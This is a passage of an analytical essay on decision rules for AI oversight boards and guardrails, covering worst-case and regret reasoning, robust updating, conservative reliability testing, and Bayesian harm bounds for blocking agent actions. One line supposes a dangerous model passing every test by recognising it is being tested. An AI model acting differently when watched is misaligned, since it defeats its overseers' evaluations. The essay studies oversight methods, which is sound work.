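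Now suppose this person can have the bet on "black or yellow" for free. For a small fee, they can instead have a bet that wins on yellow and lets them choose between black and red if the ball isn't yellow. They pay, intending to choose red. When they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the probability of black ranges from 1/3 to 1 and that of red from 0 to 2/3, so they choose black and end up paying for the bet they could have had for free. Someone who foresaw this could avoid the loss by refusing to learn whether the ball was yellow, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who declines to look at data should be embarrassed. Smokers may reasonably throw away their cigarettes because they can't reason away a craving, but a set of probabilities is only a device for thinking, which a person is free to replace.

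Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that accepting the sure loss is irrational, but defends the person who foresees it. Information is still valuable to someone with a range of probabilities, but that person has no way to bind their later self to the plan, so they refuse the information instead. He argues that a decision maker can have any two of three properties in full, but not all three: freedom to treat unknown probabilities as cautiously as they like, decisions that depend only on what can still happen, and keeping to their plans. In his view, Al-Najjar and Weinstein are expressing a preference about which to give up. Nehring, who also replied to them, argues that rational choice under this kind of uncertainty aims at robustness and can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

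An institution can keep to a plan more easily than a gambler can. Before anyone switches the detector on, the overseer can write down that it will approve regardless of which colour the detector shows, until it has evidence about what the colours mean. It then has no reason to avoid the readings and can store them for later study.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that keeping to the plan can make decisions depend on irrelevant history. Suppose the bettor must bet on black or red. Neither bet wins anything on yellow, but the bettor can pay to add a prize of 10 for yellow. The minimax plan is to pay and choose red if the price is 3, but to keep the money and choose black if the price is 4. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the two situations differ only in money already spent, yet the plan requires different bets. Likewise, two overseers with the same evidence about the same agent could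 act differently because their plans covered different possibilities that never arose. This is a real drawback of commitment, but it seems less serious than holding 99% of agents for no reason.

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed narrowing the set of distributions instead. After the observation, the decision maker discards those that would overturn the plan and updates the rest. In the price-of-3 example, this means dropping every distribution that gives red a probability below 1/6. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the bettor has learned nothing that counts against those distributions. This objection is stronger for oversight. To justify approving on red, the overseer would have to discard every distribution in which red is more than about ten times as likely from a dangerous agent as from a safe one. Anyone reading its records would then think it had evidence that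 red is a weak warning. It is more honest to keep the full range on file and record that the decision follows a plan.

### Where should the range end?

A sceptic may also ask why the board's range for the pass rate of dangerous models runs from 50% to 90% and not from 40% to 95%. If the edges are vague, the board could weight each distribution by how firmly it belongs in the set. Grünwald and Halpern note that this leads back to a single distribution and ordinary Bayesian decisions, but they reply that some edges are natural. The Monty Hall host never reveals the car, so the probability that he does is exactly zero. A set defined by a known base rate and a completely unknown link also has natural edges.

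The range of pass rates has no such edges, so the objection succeeds there, but it matters less than it seems to because the minimax decision depends only on whether the range of posteriors includes the 1% threshold. After ten passes, the board only needs to decide whether it can rule out pass rates above about 79%. Moving the upper edge from 90% to 95% does not change the decision. The board can use the range this way to identify which disagreement matters, and can report that disagreement without adopting the minimax rule.

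Walley's approach, as Grünwald and Halpern describe it, counts one action as at least as good as another only if its expected loss is no higher under any distribution in the set, rather than ranking actions by their worst cases. He showed that updating every distribution in the set is then the only coherent method. After the detector shows red, neither approving nor holding is better under every distribution. The approach therefore avoids a reversal from "approve" to "hold", but it leaves the overseer undecided, and someone still has to choose between the two.

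### Keeping account of what did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, builds commitment to a plan into the update. An ordinary update deletes the outcomes the observation ruled out and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Kosoy's update records for each distribution what the plan was expected to yield if the observation had been different. It also doesn't rescale each distribution separately, so a distribution that gave the observation a tiny probability does not gain full weight afterwards.

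In the detector example, suppose the overseer planned to approve on green and then sees red. If exactly the dangerous agents show red, approving on red contributes an expected loss of 0.099 and the recorded loss for green is 0. If exactly the safe agents show red, approving on red contributes nothing and the recorded loss for green is 0.099. The total is 0.099 in both cases and under every other distribution in the set. Holding on red would lower the total to 0 in the first case but raise it to 1.098 in the second. The overseer therefore approves, as it had planned, without discarding any distribution.

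*Elementary Infra-Bayesianism*, an informal introduction, describes the record with a function g, which expresses how much one cares about outcomes that the evidence has made unlikely or impossible. When g is zero, the update is close to applying Bayes' rule to each prior separately. In its simulation of a search for a phone in a dark room, with g set to 1, the prior that had predicted the evidence badly gained a great deal of weight. This kind of update keeps a neglected possibility under consideration where an error would be catastrophic, but it is also very sensitive to outliers, so a little noise could make the searcher start over.

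## Should the overseer guard against the worst outcome or the worst regret?

A worst-case rule needs a definition of "worst". It can mean the lowest payoff an action might bring, or the largest shortfall from what the best action would have brought in the same circumstances. When a board has more than two options, the two definitions can lead to different decisions.

### One table, two answers

Suppose the review board can release the model fully, hold it, or release it under monitoring to a limited group of users. An action's regret in a given state is how far its payoff falls below the highest payoff available in that state.

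| | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Lowest payoff | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Monitored release | 8 | −5 | −5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Write w(a, s) for the payoff of action a in state s. Wald's rule is to choose the action with the largest

minₛ w(a, s)

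Wald worked with losses, so statisticians call his rule minimax. With payoffs the same rule goes by the name maximin or maxmin. It tells the board to hold, because holding can never bring less than 0. Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. His rule is to choose the action with the smallest

maxₛ [max_b w(b, s) − w(a, s)]

where b ranges over all the available actions. It selects monitored release, whose largest regret is 5.

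Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes the minimax-regret action as uniformly nearest to the optimum. He adds that nearly everyone agrees on avoiding inadmissible actions, but that there is no clearly best way to choose among the rest. A Bayesian chooses by the probability of danger, p. Full release is worth 10 − 110p on average and monitored release 8 − 13p, so the Bayesian releases fully if p is below about 2%, monitors if it is between 2% and 62%, and holds if it is higher. Minimax regret chooses monitoring, as does every Bayesian in the middle range, while Wald's rule chooses to hold, which a Bayesian would do only if p were above about 62%.

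This difference did not show in the earlier two-action examples because they measured each loss relative to the best choice in that state. A board that minimised its worst loss on that scale was minimising its worst regret, which is why it held with probability 99% whenever its range of probabilities included the 1% threshold. If it had counted the plain losses (1 for any delay, 100 for releasing a dangerous model), it would have held every time under Wald's rule.

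Test results widen the gap. Wald's theory compares plans made before anyone sees the data. Suppose the two-action board has no prior and thinks a dangerous model might pass each test as often as 90% of the time. One plan is to approve after n clean passes and otherwise hold. If the model is dangerous, the plan's expected loss can reach 1 + 99 × 0.9ⁿ, which always exceeds the 1 unit the board loses by holding regardless. Wald's rule therefore never approves, however many tests the model passes. The plan's largest regret is 99 × 0.9ⁿ, while the largest regret from holding regardless is 1, which occurs if the model is safe. The plan therefore has the smaller largest regret when n is at least 44. A Bayesian who began at even odds and assumed the 90% pass rate would also need 44 clean passes to approve.

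### How low is the worst case?

A central objection to maximin is that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are (Puppe and Schlag 2006). Suppose the board adds a third state to its table, in which another developer's system causes a disaster whatever the board does. The board's model would help slightly with the recovery, so the payoffs are −995 for full release, −998 for monitored release and −1,000 for holding. Each action's lowest payoff now comes from this state, so maximin recommends full release. The board would risk a payoff of −100 to save 5 units in a catastrophe it cannot prevent. Minimax regret still recommends monitored release, because the regrets in the new state are only 0, 3 and 5.

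Puppe and Schlag also examine the axioms that John Milnor used in 1954 to justify maximin. The axioms still single out maximin if the ranges of possible payoffs in different states overlap. If some states are always worse than all the others, a decision maker can ignore them without violating the axioms. An overseer using maximin should therefore leave out disasters that no available action would much affect.

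In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst case a milder form, maxmin expected utility. The overseer keeps a set C of probability distributions and chooses the action with the largest

min over P in C of E_P[u(a)]

where E_P[u(a)] is the expected utility of action a under distribution P. Two of their axioms do most of the work. If someone is indifferent between two gambles, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either, which expresses a liking for hedges. And mixing both gambles with the same certain payoff must not reverse a preference between them. When C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility.

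In the board's table, no action gets better as the probability of danger rises, so following this rule is the same as being a Bayesian who assigns danger the highest probability in the range. With a range of 1% to 20%, monitored release is worth at least 5.4, and the board chooses it. With no information, the range is 0% to 100%, and the board holds.

Under maxmin expected utility, the lower end of the range doesn't affect the decision. A board whose range is 1% to 65% holds, just as it would if its range were 64% to 65%. If the true probability is 1%, holding yields 8.9 units less than full release. If it is 65%, monitored release would have been only 0.45 units worse than holding. Under minimax regret, a board with the same 1% to 65% range compares each action with the best one at each probability and chooses monitored release, whose largest regret is about 1. Maxmin expected utility is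 also vulnerable to dilation, because an observation that widens the range raises its upper end.

### Options that nobody takes

The standard objection to minimax regret is that adding or removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the others looks best, because regret depends on what else was available.

Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, to quarantine the model and study it. This has a value of −5 if the model is safe, but 6 if it is dangerous, because the staff learn how to prevent the fault in later models. Then suppose someone proposes an unrestricted launch with no safeguards, which has a value of 16 if the model is safe and −300 if it is dangerous.

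| | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Largest regret, original options | Largest regret with quarantine added | Largest regret with launch added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 10 | −100 | 100 | 106 | 106 |
| Monitored release | 8 | −5 | **5** | 11 | **11** |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 10 | **10** | 16 |
| Quarantine | −5 | 6 | | 15 | 21 |
| Unrestricted launch | 16 | −300 | | | 306 |

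With quarantine on the list, monitored release falls 11 short of the best option if the model is dangerous, so the board switches to holding. If the reckless launch is added too, the board switches back to monitored release, because holding a safe model now falls 16 short of the best option. Neither a Bayesian nor a follower of Wald's rule would change their preference between monitored release and holding when these options are added.

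A defender of minimax regret can reply that the options on the list matter because they show how much the board could have achieved. This argument holds for quarantine, which would have helped, but not for the unrestricted launch, which a developer could propose only to make holding look worse. A board that uses minimax regret should therefore fix its list of options in advance and leave out any that its policy forbids.

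When decisions are made in stages, a further question is whether the list should still include options that earlier choices have closed off, which Halpern and Leung (2015) study in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*. Suppose the board holds the model for a month, and in that time the team that could have run the quarantine disbands. If the board drops quarantine from the list, it will now prefer monitored release, although it has learned nothing about the model. If it keeps quarantine on the list, it will go on holding the model. Halpern and Leung characterise the conditions that guarantee a form of consistency over time when forgone options count, but the decision then depends on history.

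### Learning from a source of unknown quality

The rules so far are for choosing actions. Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, apply minimax regret to beliefs. Their decision maker wants to know which of two states is true and sees n signals from a source whose accuracy, π, could be anything from 50% (worthless) to 100% (perfect). Before seeing any data, the decision maker chooses a rule that assigns a belief to every possible set of signals. Regret is the expected squared difference between that belief and the belief of a Bayesian who knows π. The decision maker chooses the rule that minimises the largest regret over all possible accuracies.

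With one signal and an even prior, the informed Bayesian moves to π in favour of the state that the signal indicates. Someone who moves to b instead has a regret of (π − b)². For any b, this regret is largest either at π = 1/2, where the signal is worthless and the informed Bayesian stays at 1/2, or at π = 1, where the signal is perfect and the informed Bayesian moves to 1. The largest regret is therefore smallest when b is the midpoint, 3/4.

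This also explains why the data would have no effect if the same exercise used maxmin utility. The table shows squared error relative to the truth, so lower is better.

| Belief after the signal | Expected error if the source is worthless | Expected error if the source is perfect | Worst error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
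| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the source is worthless, the error cannot fall below 0.25, and any reaction to the source increases it. An overseer who only wants to minimize the worst error therefore keeps the prior, however much data arrives. Regret is the error minus the part that even the informed Bayesian could not avoid, so ignoring a source that turns out to be good also adds to regret.

The same benchmark changes the advice about the detector whose colours Grünwald and Halpern's overseer could not interpret and ignored. Suppose the overseer knows that the detector is either perfect, showing red for exactly the dangerous agents, or worthless, showing red for half of all agents at random. Holding every red agent is 0.45 units per agent worse than ignoring the colours if the detector is worthless, and 0.099 better if it is perfect. The overseer minimises its worst regret by holding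 about 18% of red agents and approving the rest. But if red might also mean that an agent is safe, the worst regret is smallest when the overseer ignores the colours. Che and colleagues assume that signals are not misleading in this way, and an overseer would need grounds for assuming the same.

The result for one signal does not depend much on squared error, which gives equal weight to decisions with high and low thresholds. Logarithmic scoring, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily, gives 4/5 instead of 3/4. The review board would not approve a model at either figure, since even a belief of 4/5 that the model is safe leaves a 20% probability of danger.

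More signals reduce the largest regret, but less than one might expect. With two signals, the rule moves to about 79% if they agree, and the largest regret falls from 0.0625 to about 0.043. As the number of signals, n, grows, a long unanimous run would identify a perfect source, so the most harmful source changes from a mixture of perfect and worthless to a mixture of a worthless source and one whose accuracy is about 0.5 + 0.8/√n. For 10,000 signals, that accuracy is 50.8%, which produces on average 80 more correct signals than a coin would, but a coin's count has a standard deviation of 50. The informed Bayesian would find those signals useful, but the decision maker could not confidently distinguish them from noise. If the source's accuracy can shrink in this way as n grows, the largest regret never falls to zero, even with unlimited data.

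A real source usually has a fixed accuracy. If that accuracy is above 50%, the robust rule finds the truth, but slowly. Its expected squared error falls as exp(−C√n), while an informed Bayesian's falls at least as fast as exp(−cn), for constants C and c that depend on the accuracy. The robust rule is slower because it allows for a source barely more accurate than a coin flip, and the source it guards against gets weaker as the sample grows. Its log odds therefore grow in proportion to √n rather than n. Che and colleagues call the difference in speed the price of robustness. Reducing the error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about twice as much data for the informed Bayesian and about four times as much for the robust rule.

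However, the robust rule does not always update slowly. If the single signal came from a source that is right 60% of the time, moving to 3/4 would be an overreaction. With small samples the rule sometimes moves belief too far, and it reliably moves belief too little only with large samples. It is best suited to an overseer who has a new test, no record of its accuracy and several decisions that depend on the same belief. An overseer who can run the test on known cases should measure its accuracy and avoid these errors. The rule also requires knowing the sample size in advance, and Che and colleagues leave the case where signals arrive one at a time to later work.

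### Charging for distance from a reference model

Many overseers have a model they partly trust, and want to guard against errors near it without planning for every conceivable disaster. In the early 2000s the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a method from control engineering for this purpose. An imaginary adversary may replace the overseer's probabilities q with any others, p, but pays a penalty for the distance between them. The value of an action a is

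min over p of { E_p[w(a)] + λ D(p ‖ q) } = −λ log E_q[exp(−w(a)/λ)]

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ is the price of distance. A high λ makes distortion expensive and gives ordinary expected utility. As λ approaches zero, distortion becomes free and the rule approaches Wald's.

Suppose the board's reference model gives a 1% probability of danger. The table shows the value of each option in the original release problem.

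| Price of distance, λ | Full release | Monitored release | Hold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 8.9 | 7.9 | 0 | Full release |
| 100 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 0 | Full release |
| 50 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 0 | Monitored release |
| 10 | −54 | 7.7 | 0 | Monitored release |
| 1 | −95 | −0.4 | 0 | Hold |

The board monitors at any λ between about 1.1 and 90. Nobody knows the right λ, but the board only needs to decide whether its distrust falls in that range.

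The formula shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and the shift is larger for actions that risk larger losses. At λ = 50, the adversary raises the 1% probability of danger to 8.4% when the board evaluates full release, but only to 1.3% when it evaluates monitored release. Neither figure is a belief about the model. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, a chapter on Hansen's website, warns that such worst-case probabilities depend on the payoffs and the available decisions and should not serve as fully confident subjective probabilities.

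An overseer can also use the method for diagnosis. Watson and Holmes suggest gradually increasing the allowed distance from the reference model and noting where the preferred action could lose its lead. The release problem is simple enough to answer without the formula. Full release loses its lead if danger is twice as likely as the board thinks, while monitored release remains better than holding until danger is 62 times as likely. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* points out that examples with two models greatly understate the method's value. When an overseer has many uncertain inputs, the minimisation finds the combination of errors that would do the most harm, so the overseer can investigate those inputs first.

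Hansen and Sargent's original version starts from a single reference model. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend it to a set Q of models that the decision maker takes seriously but suspects are all wrong. The adversary pays for the distance from the nearest member of Q:

min over p of { E_p[w(a)] + λ min over q in Q of D(p ‖ q) }

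This separates doubt about which model is right from doubt about whether any is. With an infinite λ, the rule becomes Gilboa and Schmeidler's, applied to Q, and the overseer accounts only for the first doubt. With a finite λ, the overseer also accounts for the second, by adding what Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call a protective belt of other distributions around Q.

Suppose the board has one model that puts the probability of danger at 1% and another that puts it at 10%. Full release is worth −1 under the 10% model, so the board rejects it at every λ. It chooses monitored release when λ is above about 2.2. Doubt about which model is right is enough to rule out full release, but only a strong fear that both models are wrong would stop monitored release. An overseer who separates these two doubts knows whether to collect evidence that would decide between the models or to look for a model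 that nobody has proposed.

### Caution that follows the evidence

None of these penalties settles how large λ should be. Lanzani ties it to the record. His agent updates the probabilities of its models by Bayes' rule and applies Hansen and Sargent's penalty to each one, then averages the results. The strength of the agent's concern, 1/λ, after t observations is

1/λ = (1/ct) × log(best fit of any distribution / best fit of the agent's models)

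where "fit" is the probability of the observed data and c is a positive constant. The class of comparison distributions needs some restriction when outcomes are continuous, because otherwise one could always fit the past perfectly. If the agent's models explain the data almost as well as anything could, the concern fades and the agent behaves like a Bayesian. If they keep failing, it stays cautious.

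Lanzani illustrates the benefit with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, winning or losing 1 on each bet, and its two models put the chance of heads at 90% and 40%. Bayes' rule converges on 40%, the closer of the two, so a plain Bayesian bets on tails forever and loses 0.2 per toss on average. Under Lanzani's rule, the log ratio settles at about 0.081 per toss. With c = 0.1, the concern is then about 0.81, and the agent prefers staying out to betting whenever the concern is above 0.41. It avoids the loss, but without a better model it never discovers that betting on heads would win 0.2 per toss on average.

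Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the agent's long-run average payoff is never much below what it could guarantee in every outcome, and is close to the best possible if one of its models is very nearly right. In some decision problems, rules that become cautious much more or much less readily fail to achieve at least one of these results. The proof assumes that a single model fits best whatever the agent does. The right c also differs from problem to problem, so an overseer cannot reuse a value from one setting in another. He also finds that this kind of caution can make some biases worse, including the neglect of correlation between pieces of evidence.

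The rule would have helped the board whose dangerous model passed 90 of 100 tests. The log ratio in that case is 0.14 per test, about 25 times the average for a safe model that passes 99% of tests, the rate the board assumed. The poor fit did not show in the posterior, but under the rule it would have directly raised the level of concern.

Lanzani's agent can alternate between cautious and aggressive policies when caution makes surprises less likely. He applies the rule to a central bank whose simple models explain the results of a conservative policy well but those of a more aggressive policy badly. The good fit under the conservative policy makes the bank less concerned, so it tries the aggressive one, sees its models fit badly, and retreats. A review board could similarly alternate between monitored and full release, relaxing after each quiet period under monitoring and tightening after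 each surprise. Quiet periods under monitoring provide little evidence about how the model behaves without it, so the board should base the decision to relax on tests of the model's unmonitored behavior.

Lanzani's rule has no effect when the record is clean. After ten passes, the "safe" hypothesis has given the data a probability of 1, so no other distribution can fit better and the concern is zero. The same would happen if a dangerous model had passed by recognising every test, because the rule responds only when the hypotheses explain the data poorly.

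## How much safe behaviour should it take to earn approval?

A board also has to decide how long a clean record should be before it approves a system. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors, have worked on this problem for decades. They usually look for evidence that a system's failure rate is below a stated limit, rather than sorting systems into safe and dangerous.

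About 30,000 independent trials without a failure support 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n trials without a failure. If p is 1 in 10,000, that chance drops to 5% at n = 29,956. For other small limits, the number of trials needed is roughly 3/p. A limit of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially strict for a popular model, since it allows 100 failures in a day of a million tasks.

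Here, 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass every trial at most 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that this particular system is below the limit, the board needs a prior. A Bayesian who starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 29,955 clean trials to be 95% sure, one fewer than the count without a prior. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because that prior gives even odds that the system fails more than half the time.

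*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out two further assumptions behind such counts. The grader must report every failure, and each kind of case must come up in testing as often as it does in use. An assessor is never certain that either holds, and must use judgement to decide how much that doubt should lower their confidence.

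### One belief and its worst case

The same paper introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then uses the least favourable posterior that any prior consistent with those beliefs would produce.

The motivating case was Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure strongly enough, and the regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review of the plant's other protections. Bishop and colleagues recall that people at the time seemed to be arguing that being fairly confident of the strict figure allowed them to treat the weaker one as certain. They set out to find when this reasoning is valid.

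Let x be the assessor's doubt, so that they are confident to degree 1 − x that the failure probability is at most y. Every prior that fits this belief puts a share 1 − x somewhere between 0 and y, and a share x somewhere between y and 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average over the prior. It is highest when both shares sit as far up as they can, with 1 − x at exactly y and x at 1, which is a system that always fails. The average is then

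(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If the system is assumed certain to fail when the claim is wrong, 99% confidence in a failure probability of 0.001 gives an overall failure probability of about 0.011, and about nine tenths of that comes from the 1% doubt. A stricter claim hardly lowers the total, since 99% confidence in one in a million still gives 0.010001. An assessor would need 99.91% confidence in a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to justify treating 1 in 1,000 as certain. The informal argument from the stricter figure to the looser one therefore fails at any level of confidence that experts normally express.

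Bishop and colleagues then add trials in which the system does not fail. The table applies their formulas to an assessor who starts out 99% confident that the system's probability of failure is at most 0.001. In the last column, the assessor also believes before testing that the system has a 10% chance of having no faults.

| Clean trials | Worst-case failure probability | The same, with a 10% prior chance of no faults |
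|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10% | 1.09% |
| 1 | 0.35% | 0.34% |
| 10 | 0.135% | 0.125% |
| 50 | 0.107% | 0.097% |
| 1,000 | 0.100% | 0.077% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.00004% |

The first few trials help a great deal because the worst case before testing is a system that always fails, and a single pass rules that out. After that, the values in the middle column level off. The assessor said only that the failure probability is probably no higher than 0.1%, so the worst case puts all of that confidence at exactly 0.1%, and no run of successes can move it lower.

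The last column avoids this problem, but its conclusion then depends almost entirely on the 10% chance of no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could defend such a belief about a very simple system that has been formally verified. It is hard to see how anyone could defend it about a large language model. A board might be able to defend it about a small component around the model, such as a switch that cuts off network access.

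### Miles without a fatality

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles. It treats each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of a fatality. This is only a first approximation, as the paper acknowledges, because developers keep updating the vehicles and roads differ. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. A well-known RAND Corporation study had used simple arithmetic to calculate that, at that rate, a vehicle needs 275 million fatality-free miles to support 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

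Suppose instead that the developer aimed for a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the developer succeeded, 69 million miles are enough, but at 10% confidence the vehicle needs 476 million.

These numbers come from a calculation much like the review board's original one. The worst prior puts all the assessor's confidence exactly at the developer's goal and all the doubt just above the limit, so the calculation needs only two hypotheses and one likelihood ratio. If the assessor starts out 90% confident, the odds in the vehicle's favour are 9 to 1, and clean miles have to raise them to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence. The table shows the results of the same calculation for an AI system whose developer aimed for at most one failure in a million.

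| Prior confidence that the goal has been met | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,900 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 90% | 7,500 |

The plain count of 30,000 is almost exactly what an assessor needs if they think the developer is as likely to have succeeded as failed. An assessor who thinks failure is more likely should ask for more.

Failures greatly increase the number of miles this method requires. Zhao and colleagues consider a fleet that has had 43 fatalities and must be shown to have a fatality rate 20% better than that of human drivers. The plain method requires about 5 billion miles, and the conservative one requires about 79 billion, even with 90% prior confidence. The assessor said that the vehicle probably meets the goal, but not by how much. The worst case therefore assigns that 90% probability to a nearly perfect vehicle, which 43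 deaths almost rule out.

Updates can also require a lot of testing, which matters more for AI developers because they retrain their models often. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B inherits the record and needs no testing. With 99% confidence, B has to drive about 19 million miles. With 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor had a direct belief about A's safety but has only a comparison for B. A board that lets a retrained model keep its predecessor's clean record is in effect claiming to be certain that the new model is no worse.

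### A worst case for one claim only

Zhao and colleagues show that finding the worst prior once and using it for every question produces optimistic answers, because the prior that is worst for one question can give a favourable answer to another.

Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in a million has seen the system pass two trials. The prior that makes failure on the next trial most likely puts the remaining 10% on a system that fails about a third of the time. Under that prior, the assessor would already be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because two passes count heavily against a system that fails so often. The correct worst case for this second question puts the 10% on a system that fails just over once in 10,000 trials. Two passes barely reduce the probability of that hypothesis, which is why the table lists 7,500 passes.

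The worst prior also changes as evidence comes in. For the assessor who began with 99% confidence in a failure rate of 0.001, after 50 clean trials it puts the remaining 1% of probability on a system that fails 2% of the time, and after 1,000 on one that fails 0.2% of the time. No one person holds this sequence of beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept this and say that such priors are a cautious reading of the evidence, not the assessor's own beliefs. A board should therefore write down its exact claim before it looks at the results, and redo the calculation if the claim changes.

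Salako and Muhammad's own claim is about the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failing. Under the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure support a 99% probability of handling the next 46, or about 82% for the next 1,000. They keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and look for the worst prior that fits them. The requirement then rises to between 39,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands, depending on the claim and on where the ranges begin and end. The smooth shape of the original prior, which someone probably chose for convenience, had therefore replaced roughly nine tenths of the testing.

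If the assessor's stated ranges are too coarse, the worst-case probability of future success falls to zero after a single failure and stays there however many successes follow. Salako and Muhammad regard this as correct, since nothing the assessor said excludes a system that is almost sure to fail. They also pass on advice from earlier work about what to do after a repair. Keeping the failure on the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is stricter than restarting the count from zero.

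### Clean runs that count against a system

All of this assumes that trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state how likely it is that results are correlated. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a trial fails if the previous one did.

In the examples, the target is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and the assessor sees a 5% chance that successes and failures come in clusters. As trials without failure accumulate, worst-case confidence in the target rises along with the ordinary Bayesian figure, then levels off and falls towards zero.

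A simplified case shows why. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that a system is good, meaning that it fails on average once in 100,000 independent trials. The other 5% is on the possibility that it misses the target and its results are perfectly correlated, so that it passes either every test or none. A good system has only a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 trials without a failure, while the bad one nearly always does. After 100,000 clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the system is good therefore drops to about 87%. After a million, it is below 0.1%, because a system that fails once in 100,000 trials would almost certainly have failed by then.

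The effect depends on a prior that rules out perfection. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which allowing a real chance that the software is fault-free removes much of the problem. I would not want a board to reject a model because it had passed too many tests. But a board that expected a few failures in a million trials and saw none should check whether the trials were too easy or the grader missed failures, as Salako and Zhao also recommend.

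### Bounding the harm of a single action

Approval covers everything a system will later do. An overseer can instead check each action just before the system takes it, and block the ones that look too risky. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a guardrail could bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is right.

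In one thought experiment, a committee of wise people hold different theories that all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but no one knows who. Averaging their forecasts works if the correct member is in the majority. If the correct member alone predicts disaster, the average will understate the danger. Using the highest forecast of harm is always safe, because the correct member's forecast can't exceed it. Real theories are not equally plausible, though, so the guardrail needs some way to discount the implausible ones.

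For independent data, their rule is to pick the theory with the largest value of

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and to use that theory's forecast of harm as the bound. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90%, 9% and 1%, and predict harm from an action with probability 0.1%, 20% and 90%. The average forecast is 2.8%. The products are 0.0009, 0.018 and 0.009, so the rule picks the second theory and reports 20%. A guardrail that blocks anything above 10% would stop the action, although the average would have let it through.

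Bengio and colleagues prove that, if the true theory is on the list and there is enough independent data, the reported figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory's posterior eventually exceeds that of every other theory. Any other theory with a higher product of posterior and predicted harm must then predict more harm than the true theory does. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and the bound can fail before that point. If the third theory in the example is true, the real risk is 90% but the guardrail reports 20%.

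A different rule applies when the data are not independent. It keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a share α of the combined posterior of that theory and all more probable ones, then takes the highest forecast of harm among the theories kept. With α at 5%, the example still gives 20%. With α at 0.5%, the third theory is kept and the result rises to 90%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every moment, provided that α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. Whoever sets α must therefore assume a lower bound on the true theory's prior without knowing which theory is true.

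Both guarantees require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues give a counterexample much like Grünwald and van Ommen's, in which a coin is fair but the observer believes it is biased towards either heads or tails. As the tosses continue, the posterior switches between the two theories infinitely often, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. If only the theory that favours heads predicts that an action is harmful, the guardrail will block the action in some periods and allow it in others, even though the real risk stays the same.

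A later version of the paper tests the guardrails in a small simulation. An agent chooses among ten levers for up to 25 turns and receives a random reward each time, but the machine explodes if any single reward exceeds a limit. The levers with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, and the agent has to infer which they are from 1,024 equally likely possibilities. Over 10,000 runs, a very low α prevented nearly all explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent collected little reward. A high α rejected few actions, and the machine often exploded. Values in between performed about as well as averaging the forecasts, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. To guarantee the bound with 95% probability here, α would have to be below 0.005%, well within the range where the agent does almost nothing.

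In the simulation, even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when it permitted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm, because 25 actions at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 actions, an overseer has to block any action with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of harm.

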